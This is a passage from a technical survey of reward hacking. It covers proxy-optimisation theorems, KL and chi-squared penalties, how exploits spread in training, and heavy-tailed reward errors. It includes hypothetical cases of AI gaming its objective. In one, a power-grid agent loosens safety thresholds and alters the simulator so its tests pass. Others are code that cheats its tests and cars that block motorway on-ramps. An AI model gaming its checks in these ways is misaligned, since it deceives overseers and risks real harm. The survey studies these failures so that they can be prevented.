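How far true utility falls depends on how low the attributes omitted from the proxy can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if these attributes can go low enough, true utility ends below any chosen level, whichever attributes the proxy includes and however the optimiser works. The result requires compactness, which means that moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level. Compactness holds, for example, if the benefit from each further unit of an attribute, relative to the resources it uses,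 shrinks steadily towards zero.

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) shows how omitting an attribute from the proxy can be harmless without this condition. Suppose two attributes x and y can add up to at most 5, and true utility is x + 2y. If the proxy counts only y, the optimiser moves everything from x to y. Each unit moved adds 2 to true utility and removes 1, so the result also maximises true utility.

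Neth also argues that compactness doesn't guarantee harm, because the lower limits on the omitted attributes may stop the fall. If the recommendation system had started with all four attributes at 3, fully optimising the proxy would have raised true utility from 12 to 14.14. Compactness is also stricter than necessary, since it excludes every utility function that has a lowest value, although proxies can do harm there too. The theorem describes only the eventual outcome, not how long it takes to get there. The NeurIPS meta-review (2020), which summarises the reviewers' opinions, also raised a concern about how well the results apply to current real-world settings.

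A related argument concerns a model's limited effort instead of resources in the world. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, call reward hacking a "structural equilibrium". They assume that an evaluation measures only some of the qualities that matter, and that a model's behaviour reflects both the evaluation and the true objective. They prove that the model then puts less effort into the unmeasured qualities than would be ideal, and that its true performance falls short of the best achievable.

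This shortfall can be small. Suppose a model splits one unit of effort between two equally valuable qualities, each of which grows with the square root of the effort put into it. The evaluation measures only the first, and the model's behaviour depends equally on the evaluation and the true objective. The model then splits its effort 80 to 20. Its true performance is 1.34, only 5% below the 1.41 that an even split would give. The theorem covers small shortfalls like this one as well as disastrous ones, and it does not imply that performance falls below its starting level.

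Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as models use more tools, because every pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and 100 tools form 4,950. If evaluation effort grows only in proportion to the number of tools, the share of qualities it covers shrinks towards zero. The damage still depends on how much the unmeasured qualities matter.

### Changing the objective before it does harm

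The scarcity model also provides a remedy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the gain in true utility per unit of resources spent on it. If the proxy consists of the most sensitive attributes, improving it also improves true utility, at least for small changes. People can therefore let the optimiser run for a while, measure the sensitivities again, and then either choose new attributes or stop.

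In the recommendation example, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement but only 0.07 for diversity and well-being. Rewarding revenue and engagement is therefore the right choice until all four attributes reach 5, where their sensitivities are equal and stopping secures the full total of 20.

The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

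- People know which attributes matter most in the current state.
- The optimiser doesn't waste resources, so it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one in the proxy.
- It moves slowly enough for people to react.

Without the second assumption, an optimiser could destroy large amounts of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. It might then do great harm before the first update, and the safest choice would be to switch it off at once.

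Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an optimiser that holds constant every attribute the proxy omits. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then an equal gain in true utility. Combining this optimiser with regular updates to the proxy leads to the best possible state, although they acknowledge that each part would be hard to build. Their theorem of inevitable harm therefore applies to a proxy that stays fixed while the optimiser is free to affect everything else.

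### Rewards that are almost right

Including every attribute people value does not remove the danger either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that include all these attributes but trade them off differently than people do. It calls a state efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling, and proves that for every efficient state, including any that people dislike, some such proxy leads there.

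In the recommendation example, one efficient state has revenue at 10 and everything else at zero, for a true utility of 10. Optimizing a proxy that counts all four attributes but gives revenue 100 times the weight of each of the others leads to a state close to that one, with a true utility of 10.3. This is worse than leaving diversity and well-being out of the proxy, which gives a true utility of 14.14.

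Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that are correct almost everywhere. They call a proxy catastrophic if sufficiently strong optimisation drives true value to its minimum. In a world with finitely many states, none of them perfect, a catastrophic proxy exists as soon as the training process allows an error in a single state. Their example is a railway junction where two trains can each go straight or turn:

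| State | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and collide | 0.0 | 1.0 |

One argument is a proof that, in a continuous world, a catastrophic proxy exists however strict the training standard is, as long as it tolerates some error. The proof adds a narrow spike to the true value function at the worst state. The spike can be so narrow that it hardly affects the average error, but it is the highest point of the proxy, so unlimited optimisation ends there.

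Much depends on how hard that state is to reach. Suppose a collision starts with a probability of one in a million and the other three states are equally likely. One of the optimisers Cross and colleagues describe uses the same exponential formula as the DPO derivation, with the proxy value as the reward and k, the strength of optimisation, in place of 1/β. The average true value rises from 0.67 at the start to 0.90 at k = 60, where the policy has moved only 1.1 nats from its starting point. It falls to half that level at about k = 127 and is almost zero at k = 200, where the divergence is 13.8 nats. Optimising this proxy therefore improves the outcome over a wide range of k, even though the proxy is catastrophic by definition.

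Cross and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems show only that catastrophic proxies exist, not how likely training is to produce them. They consider the proxy with the spike unnatural, and expect the most natural proxies that meet a strict standard to be well aligned. Estimating the risk would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training could produce, which their model does not include.

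### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how much designers would have to specify to make a proxy safe. They study consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. The agent in their model knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

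They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the performance levels of two agents. The first agent knows nothing about its environment or its goal, so it achieves little but does little harm. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by a random neural network falls over. The second agent understands its environment perfectly but pursues an arbitrary goal. It is far more dangerous because it may rearrange the world to suit that goal.

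The harm therefore comes from the agent's competence. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that maintains the software for a power grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get any change accepted. A highly capable agent might notice that most outages are protective shutdowns, loosen the safety thresholds that trigger them, and then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. This would increase its reward but risk a disastrous blackout.

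To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true reward:

information ≥ (1/p) · D( V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2 )

V† is the safety threshold. V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when a capable agent pursues the best goal one could pick without knowing anything about the true reward or the environment. D(a ‖ b) is the KL divergence between two coin flips with heads probabilities a and b, in that order. p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome, averaged over the environments it might face.

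The factor 1/p arises because the designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be achievable. The agent in effect goes down the proxy's ranking until it finds an outcome it can achieve. If each outcome is achievable with probability p, the agent goes through about 1/p outcomes on average, so the top 1/p outcomes need to be mostly safe.

With a threshold of 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. A comparison of two responses provides at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 billion comparisons. Gao and colleagues used 100,000 in their experiments. But if p is one in a thousand, about 4,000 bits meet the bound.

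The large numbers depend on an assumption that true rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Reward models are useful because this assumption is false. Someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike others, and a network can learn the pattern from examples. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same reward. The bound then depends on the probability p that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a group. They argue that p could remain tiny, assuming that similar outcomes are either all achievable or all out of reach. But if a group is as broad as "the grid keeps running safely", a capable agent can probably reach it in most environments. With p = 0.5, the bound is only 8 bits.

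They also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. Suppose a KL penalty holds the agent near an uninformed starting policy, and let λ measure the strength of optimisation, with a larger λ meaning a weaker penalty. However little information the designers can provide, there is some proxy and some positive λ for which the agent does better than any uninformed policy, as long as some of the best uninformed policies turn out to be better than others. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount therefore helps. The theorem doesn't establish how large the benefit is or how to find the right amount. It also guarantees an improvement only over an agent that knows nothing, which is a much lower baseline than a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text.

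### Where the path turns and when to stop

Finding the right amount requires knowing where along the path true reward starts to fall. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) approach this through geometry in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, counting later steps less. A policy's average reward is then the sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards. The possible frequencies form a polytope (a shape with flat faces) whose corners are policies without randomness.

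With one prompt and three possible responses, the polytope is a triangle, and each point in it is a set of three probabilities. Suppose response A has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 0, B has 2 and 3, and C has 3 and 1. Training starts in the centre and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest:

| Stage | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
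| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Path reaches the edge | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2.60 | 1.80 |
| End | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

Training first takes probability away from A, an option that is bad under both rewards. Once A has none left, the path has to turn and follow the edge of the triangle. Training can then raise the proxy further only by moving probability from B to C, which lowers the true reward.

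The same thing can happen in larger polytopes. Inside the polytope, the path runs straight in the direction of the proxy, and true reward rises as long as the two rewards point less than 90 degrees apart. Each time the path reaches a boundary, it bends, and true reward may rise or fall from there. The risk of a fall increases as training continues, because each new stretch of the path adds less proxy reward per unit of distance. The risk is smaller when the angle between the two rewards is small.

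Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule. Suppose the developers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. They should stop before the first step for which

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ · ‖R‖

where ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's reward vector, after removing the part that is the same for all policies. A low gain for the distance means that the path is no longer heading where the proxy points. Past this limit, at least one true reward within the angle θ would fall.

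In the triangle, the rewards are 60 degrees apart and ‖R‖ is 2.16, so the limit is 1.87. The gain per unit of distance is 2.16 on the way to the edge and 0.71 along it, so the rule stops the run at the edge, where true reward peaks at 1.80.

The rule guarantees that true reward never falls during the run, whichever reward within the angle θ is the true one. But it also stops some runs that should continue. If the proxy in the example had been exactly right but the developers had known only that it was within 60 degrees of the true reward, they would have stopped at 2.6 instead of reaching 3. To continue past the edge, they would have needed to know that the angle was no more than about 19 degrees.

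Karwowski and colleagues tested both the explanation and the stopping rule in small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, with randomly generated rewards. True reward fell at some point in 19.3% of about 30,000 experiments. The rule prevented every fall, but it gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind of environment. We can infer little about language models from the 19.3% figure, because it depends on how the researchers generated the rewards.

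The rule's guarantee also requires θ to be at least as large as the real angle. If θ is too small, the true reward may fall as far as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from expert judgements, but for a language model this would mean assessing the true reward across a huge range of possible texts. Stopping after a fixed number of steps is much easier but has no such guarantee.

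Stopping early also doesn't change the reward, so if someone resumes training in the triangle with the same proxy, the path continues from the edge to response C. Karwowski and colleagues outline an alternative in which developers obtain a more accurate proxy, with a smaller θ, whenever the rule would stop the run. If they can keep reducing θ towards zero, training ends at the policy that is best under the true reward.

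### From the theorems to a training run

The scarcity argument is the most direct support for claim 1, but its proof assumes that the optimiser can always turn freed resources into a higher score, which can be false for automatic checkers. A checker's score often has a maximum of 1, so once a program passes every test, making it less readable or less general can't raise the score. A correct program and one that cheats to pass every test both maximise the proxy, and the theorem doesn't determine which one training will produce. The assumption fits reward models better, since their scores usually have no fixed maximum and a slightly longer or more flattering answer may always score a little higher.

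These theorems don't establish claim 2, that real runs get close enough to a bad optimum for it to matter, because none of them gives a number of steps after which true performance must fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and Cross and colleagues describe a limit, and Marklund and colleagues assume an agent that can already find the best policy. Karwowski and colleagues follow the steepest path through a space of exact frequencies, whereas language model training estimates its direction from a few sampled responses and changes millions or billions of shared parameters at once. Longer runs and more capable models do, however, bring training closer to the ideal optimiser that the theorems assume.

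For claim 3, the effect of a countermeasure depends on what it changes. Stopping early prevents harm only until someone trains for longer. Updating the objective changes the end state of training, and in the models of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and of Karwowski and colleagues, it can lead to the best outcome. This is a counterexample to the claim that every countermeasure merely delays failure, although it relies on better information about the true reward than developers usually have. A permanent limit on optimisation, such as a fixed λ in Goldilocks' Law, also changes the end state, because the best policy under the limit stays the same however long training runs. Whether that policy is good depends on the strength of the limit and on how often the proxy makes extremely large errors.

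## What a fixed penalty for drifting from the starting model achieves

The usual permanent limit on optimisation in language model training is the KL penalty. With this penalty, training maximises

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E[r] is the policy's average proxy reward and π₀ is the reference model, which in this section is always the starting model. The coefficient β is the price of drift. At β = 0.2, a change that costs 1 nat is worth making only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.2. The penalty slows training down, but it also determines where training ends.

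### The policy where training settles

The best policy under this objective is the one from which DPO starts:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the starting model, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof that no other policy does better. Solving the formula for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

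E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The term β · ln Z is the same for every policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π* is the unique optimum. Any other policy falls short of it by exactly β times its divergence from π*, so improving the penalised objective is the same as reducing this divergence. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also contains a form of this result.

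The formula does not include the length of the run. If β, the reward and the reference model stay the same, a run that keeps improving its objective approaches π*, where the objective cannot be improved further. A real run may stop short of π* because its updates are noisy and it never samples some responses. The argument requires Z to be finite, which it is not for some kinds of reward error.

### A rare exploit under a fixed penalty

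Suppose a model can respond to a prompt in only two ways, with an ordinary attempt or with an exploit. The exploit has a starting probability p₀ and earns Δ more reward. Writing logit(p) for ln( p/(1 − p) ), the formula for π* gives its final probability:

logit(p_end) = logit(p₀) + Δ/β

For an exploit that starts at 0.0001 and earns 1 more than an ordinary attempt, the result depends heavily on β:

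| β | Final share of responses using the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.07% |
| 0.20 | 1.5% |
| 0.15 | 7.3% |
| 0.10 | 69% |
| 0.05 | 99.998% |

The exploit ends up in more than half of responses if β is below about 0.109, so halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 turns an occasional exploit into a dominant one.

Training settles at these levels because the slope of the objective with respect to p is Δ − β · ( logit(p) − logit(p₀) ). The slope is positive below the final level and negative above it, so if an exploit becomes more common than that level, training makes it rarer again.

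The penalty limits the exploit more than it delays it. In a simple model of training that follows the exact gradient with respect to logit(p), the exploit takes about 37% longer to reach 1% of responses with β = 0.2 than with no penalty. It then levels off at 1.5%, whereas without the penalty it continues towards 100%.

The formula treats useful behaviour in the same way. A correct solution to a hard problem that also starts at 0.0001 and earns 1 more than a failed attempt would be stuck at 1.5% too. In practice a prompt may allow both. Suppose failed attempts earn 0, genuine solutions earn 0.8 because they miss a few tests, and the exploit earns 1. Genuine solutions start at 5% and the exploit at 0.01%:

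| β | Genuine solution | Exploit | Failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 73.9% | 0.4% | 25.7% |
| 0.10 | 97.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 0.05 | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.02 | 2.2% | 97.8% | 0.0% |

Here β = 0.1 works well, since a stronger penalty leaves many failures and a much weaker one lets the exploit dominate. If genuine solutions also earned a reward of 1, they would remain 500 times as common as the exploit at every β, as in the starting model, so the exploit's share could never exceed 0.2%. The danger comes from exploits that score higher than honest work, or from prompts where the model has almost no honest way to succeed.

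The values of β that developers use can be too low to contain even very rare exploits. *Lecture 10*, from Lambert's course on post-training, gives 0.05 as the current fixed β in open-instruct, a public training codebase. At that value, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds of a behaviour by e²⁰, or about 485 million. GRPO weakens the penalty further because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so a difference of 1 counts as roughly 2 or more. Under GRPO, even β = 0.2 would let the exploit in the two-behaviour example spread to most responses.

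In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) study where GRPO training ends up when an automatic checker makes mistakes. They divide the responses to a prompt into right and wrong ones and assume the checker passes each kind at a fixed rate. Without a drift penalty, the share of wrong responses falls to zero if the checker passes right ones more often, and rises to 100% if it passes wrong ones more often. Errors that don't change which kind passes more often affect only how long training takes. With a penalty of any strength, the share of wrong responses approaches a single stable level between 0 and 100%, whatever the starting mix. If the checker passes wrong responses more often, that level gets closer to 100% as the penalty gets weaker.

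A low KL divergence doesn't guarantee variety either. The penalty averages over responses the policy now gives, so it rises little when the policy abandons good responses it used to give. Moving entirely to a shortcut that made up 20% of the starting model's responses produces a KL divergence of only ln 5, or 1.6 nats. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that penalised runs collapsed onto a few such shortcuts and performed worse, while a very strong penalty (β = 1) held back all changes alike. The reference in these runs was the best policy found so far instead of the starting model, so they don't test where training ends up when the reference is permanently fixed.

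### How far the penalty resembles early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested several penalty strengths with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. Runs with and without a penalty had the same gold score at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The penalty only made the gold score settle earlier along this shared curve of score against KL, so they compared it to early stopping.

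At a given KL, however, the penalised runs had a higher proxy reward. The formula for π* helps to explain this. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) points out that policies of this form have the highest possible proxy reward for their distance from the reference model. A penalised run can therefore gain more proxy reward for the same KL. In these experiments the extra proxy reward brought no measurable improvement in the gold score, so the gap between the two was wider than without a penalty. Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other reinforcement learning runs for this reason. They also warn that the result may depend strongly on their training settings.

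A fixed penalty differs from early stopping if training continues. On the illustrative curve from the earlier discussion of gold scores, the gain peaked at 1.48 and had fallen to 1.39 at 100 nats. If a developer stops an unpenalised run at 100 nats and later resumes it, the gain will keep falling, whereas a run whose penalty makes it settle at 100 nats keeps a gain of 1.39 for as long as it lasts. But the developer has to choose β in advance, without knowing where the peak lies, while someone who tracks the true reward during a run can choose the stopping point afterwards.

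PPO, the algorithm in these experiments, also has a built-in limit that discourages large moves away from a recent version of the policy. This made KL from the starting model grow much more slowly, and it seemed to reduce overoptimisation more than the explicit penalty did, though Gao and colleagues couldn't explain why. Because the recent version changes as training continues, this limit slows drift from the starting model but doesn't cap it.

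### When a few errors are enormous

Training with the penalty can still end in a bad state even when the end state is finite, and with some rewards there is no end state. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and examines how the penalty performs for different distributions of error. The result depends on the distribution's tail, meaning how quickly the probability of an error above t shrinks as t grows. A tail is light if this probability eventually falls at least as fast as some exponential, and heavy if it falls more slowly than every exponential.

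Suppose that P(error > t) = t⁻³ for t above 1, which is a heavy tail. Under the starting model, an error above a million has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Now change the policy so that it gives such responses 0.1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. The average proxy reward rises by at least 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. The KL divergence is

0.001 · ln( 0.001 / 10⁻¹⁸ ) + 0.999 · ln 0.999 ≈ 0.03 nats

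The remaining 99.9% of responses are no better than before, so the true reward has hardly changed. If the errors were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average error by at most 0.26.

Further into the tail, the reward gained per nat of KL divergence is even higher. Giving errors above a billion a probability of 0.00001 adds at least 10,000 to the average reward and only 0.0005 nats to the divergence. The general proof works the same way. Giving errors above t a total probability of c/t adds about c to the average reward and at most about (c/t) · ln(1/P(error > t)) to the divergence. As t increases, the added divergence stays roughly constant if the tail is exponential, because the logarithm grows in proportion to t, but shrinks to zero if the tail is heavy, because the logarithm grows more slowly than t.

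Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The heavy upper tail also breaks the convergence argument, because it makes the average of exp(r/β) infinite for every β. Z is then infinite, and the penalised objective has no maximum, however strong the penalty.

Light tails can lead to the opposite result. If the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without bound as the penalty weakens towards zero.

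It matters a great deal whether the error is independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward has a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with a variance of 4 for responses within one standard deviation of the mean, and zero for all others. These errors have a light tail and average zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from the middle group, because only those responses can be greatly overrated. However high a score one selects for, the true reward of the selected responses therefore averages no more than about one standard deviation above the mean. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between the error and the true reward explains why Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall, although they also consider the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors.

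To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, and thus light-tailed, for Pythia on random sequences and for Starling on Llama's texts. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random sequences were light-tailed.

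Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. It was so improbable under Llama that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL of more than 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward, whereas the policy in the example gained 1,000 with a KL of 0.03 nats. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. A light-tailed score suggests, but does not prove, that the error is light-tailed, since a heavy-tailed error and a heavy-tailed true reward could in principle cancel out.

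These measurements are weak evidence about current reward models, which are larger and score longer responses. Later work has concentrated on remedies. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) cite Kwa and colleagues for the claim that reward-model scores can be heavy-tailed, although the scores Kwa and colleagues measured looked mostly light-tailed. Zhang, Li and colleagues deliberately made the rewards heavy-tailed in their own controlled experiments, so those experiments test a remedy but don't measure how common heavy tails are.

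The catastrophic outcome is less likely than the theorem might suggest. The theorem proves only that bad policies with high proxy reward and low KL exist, and training may not find them. A response with a starting probability of 10⁻¹⁸ would practically never appear in a run, so training would have to reach it through a series of more common responses. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that KL grows along with the reward, which would allow true reward to grow too. A reward with an upper limit, such as a checker's score between 0 and 1, rules out this kind of failure, but it doesn't rule out the takeover in the two-behaviour example, where the exploit earned only 1.

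Kwa and colleagues are less optimistic about training that holds KL near a target. The first work to train language models on human preferences did this, as Lambert describes, by adjusting β during the run, raising it by up to 2% per update when KL was too high and lowering it when KL was too low. When KL is held at a fixed level, a policy can gain more proxy reward from heavy-tailed errors by making its rare exploits more extreme and giving up some quality elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues expect the true reward to end up near the starting model's level, but they argue this from a toy model and don't prove it.

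### Charging more for rare responses

KL grows only with the logarithm of how much more common a response becomes. If an exploit starts at 0.0001 and takes over completely, the divergence is just ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence uses the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y)² / π₀(y) − 1

For the same takeover it is 9,999. In the heavy-tailed example, where the KL was 0.03 nats, it is about 10¹².

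A bound on χ² therefore limits what a policy can gain from rare errors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of any quantity can rise by at most σ · √χ², where σ is its standard deviation under the starting model. The errors in the example have a standard deviation of 0.87, so raising their average by 1,000 would require a χ² of at least 1.3 million. This limit on the average fails only if the errors have a tail so heavy that their standard deviation is infinite.

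Zhang and colleagues prove a related result for Rényi divergences, a family that includes ln(1 + χ²). For a class of heavy-tailed rewards, limiting these divergences keeps the average reward bounded, while limiting KL does not. In their experiments, which also included a search for high-scoring token sequences, higher-order Rényi penalties reduced extreme scores and kept the proxy closer to the gold reward than a KL penalty did.

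*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to training on a fixed set of comparisons. Its method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the ratio z = π(y)/π₀(y) with z + ln z, which amounts to penalising KL and χ² together. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/β). Under the mixed penalty, the limit is about 1 + R/β, up to a constant. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, these expressions equal about 485 million and 21.

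Comparing the penalties at the same β makes χ² look better than it is, because χ² is stronger at a given β. A fairer comparison sets each β so that both penalties allow the same amount of useful learning. Suppose a correct answer to one prompt starts at 5%, earns a reward 1 higher than the alternative, and should end at 80%. This requires a β of about 0.23 with KL and 0.05 with the mixed penalty. On another prompt, an exploit that starts at 0.01% with the same reward advantage then ends at 0.75% under KL and 0.18% under the mixed penalty. The exploit is still about four times rarer under the mixed penalty, which distinguishes more sharply between common and rare responses. The mixed penalty would hold back a correct answer that starts at 0.01% just as much.

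Huang and colleagues also construct a case in which the choice of penalty matters far more. The reward is fitted to n comparisons. The starting model gives a decent response, worth 0.5, half of the time, and two rare responses with probability 1/(2n) each. One rare response is worth 1 and the other 0, but with a constant probability neither appears in the data, and the fitted reward may then confuse the two. If it does, the bad response appears to be worth 0.5 more than the decent one. It starts out n times rarer, so under a KL penalty it becomes the more common of the two once β drops below 1/(2 ln n), the tipping point given by the two-behaviour formula. For n = 10,000 and β = 0.01, the model gives the bad response nearly 100% of the time under the KL penalty and 0.24% of the time under the mixed penalty. Raising β protects the KL policy here, but Huang and colleagues extend the construction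 so that no value of β works well.

Their general guarantee compares χPO with any other policy π′. Up to factors that don't depend on n, the amount by which χPO can fall short of π′ in true reward is at most

√( C / n ), where C = Σ π′(y)² / π₀(y)

C is small if π′ mostly gives responses that the starting model also gives fairly often. The policy therefore does about as well as any alternative that the data cover well, even if the fitted reward is badly wrong elsewhere. The proof assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the network can represent the best penalised policy. It also requires a suitable β, and the best value depends on quantities that nobody can observe.

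They tested the method by training a model with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged how often its summaries beat a baseline:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

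The best results of the two methods are within the margin of error, so χ² didn't raise the peak. It made longer training and a badly chosen β much less damaging. However, at β = 0.05, χPO also lost 8.5 points between one pass and four, and the experiment stopped at four passes. These results show a slower decline at β = 0.05 and suggest a stable level only at β = 0.005.

### A guarantee relative to the starting model

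Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, arrive at a χ² penalty from a new definition of reward hacking. They consider the condition that Skalse and colleagues placed on safe proxies too strict to be useful, and instead ask how designers come to choose a proxy in the first place. Designers usually have some ordinary behaviour in mind, and pick a reward that goes along with what they want under that behaviour. The definition therefore has two parts:

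- A proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy, such as the starting model.
- Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for this proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

Their example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short journeys as long as everyone drives normally. But optimising it leads the self-driving cars to block the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway speeds up, while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

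This definition excludes some of what others count as reward hacking. A policy that improves on the starting model and then loses most of its gain counts as reward hacking only if it falls below the starting level. This makes the definition easier to work with, but it also makes preventing reward hacking a more modest achievement.

For any policy that gives only responses the base policy could also give, they prove that

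(gain in true reward)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [ (gain in proxy reward)/σ_proxy − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

where both gains are relative to the base policy, and each σ is a standard deviation under the base policy. The proof puts both rewards on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, proxy − r · true, then has a variance of 1 − r². By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as before, optimisation can raise the average of this part by at most √( (1 − r²) · χ² ). Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

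With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the deduction is 0.6. A policy that has raised the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations has therefore raised the true reward by at least 0.375. If it has raised the proxy by only 0.5, the bound is negative, so the true reward may have fallen.

Training can maximise the right-hand side directly, by subtracting σ_proxy · √(1 − r²) · √χ² from the proxy reward. The base policy scores zero on this bound, so the policy that maximises it is never worse than the base policy in true reward. This holds for the end state however long training runs, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for every r between 0 and 1 there are cases where a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero.

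The guarantee also depends on knowing r. Developers could estimate it by having people rate a sample of the starting model's responses, but the sample can miss the rare errors that matter most. Suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the proxy is exact, except that it adds 1,000 to one response in a million. The correlation is then only 0.71. With a sample of 10,000 responses, developers would miss the error 99% of the time and estimate a perfect correlation, and the formula would then give a penalty of zero. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition and optimises for robustness to the range of true rewards that fit a given correlation.

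In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments with language models, the choice between a KL and a χ² penalty made little difference. A large reward model stood in for the true reward. The starting model scored 16.37 on it, and training without a penalty reduced the score to 9.16. The best KL penalty reached 16.81 and the best χ² penalty 16.94, a difference smaller than the spread between the KL runs. The χ² penalty gave more consistent results and worked over a wider range of strengths. The researchers chose the best strengths using the true reward, which a developer usually can't do. They didn't report a run trained directly on the large reward model, because enough optimisation could exploit that model too.

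The choice of what to penalize mattered more in tasks with many steps. A penalty on the policy's choices compares how likely the new policy and the base policy are to take each action in a given situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead recommend comparing the policies' occupancy measures, which are how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. In a simulator of insulin treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy could give slightly smaller doses at each step, staying close to the base policy's choices, and still let glucose drift far outside the healthy range.

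| Training in the insulin simulator | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| No penalty | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on choices | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on choices | −74.8 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −48.9 |
| χ² penalty on occupancy | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two ways of measuring drift are equivalent. They differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, where a series of small changes can lead to situations the starting model would hardly ever reach. Occupancy is harder to measure. Laidlaw and colleagues had to estimate it with a second network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, so in practice the guarantee also depends on that network's accuracy.

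## Weakening, resetting or dropping the penalty in long runs

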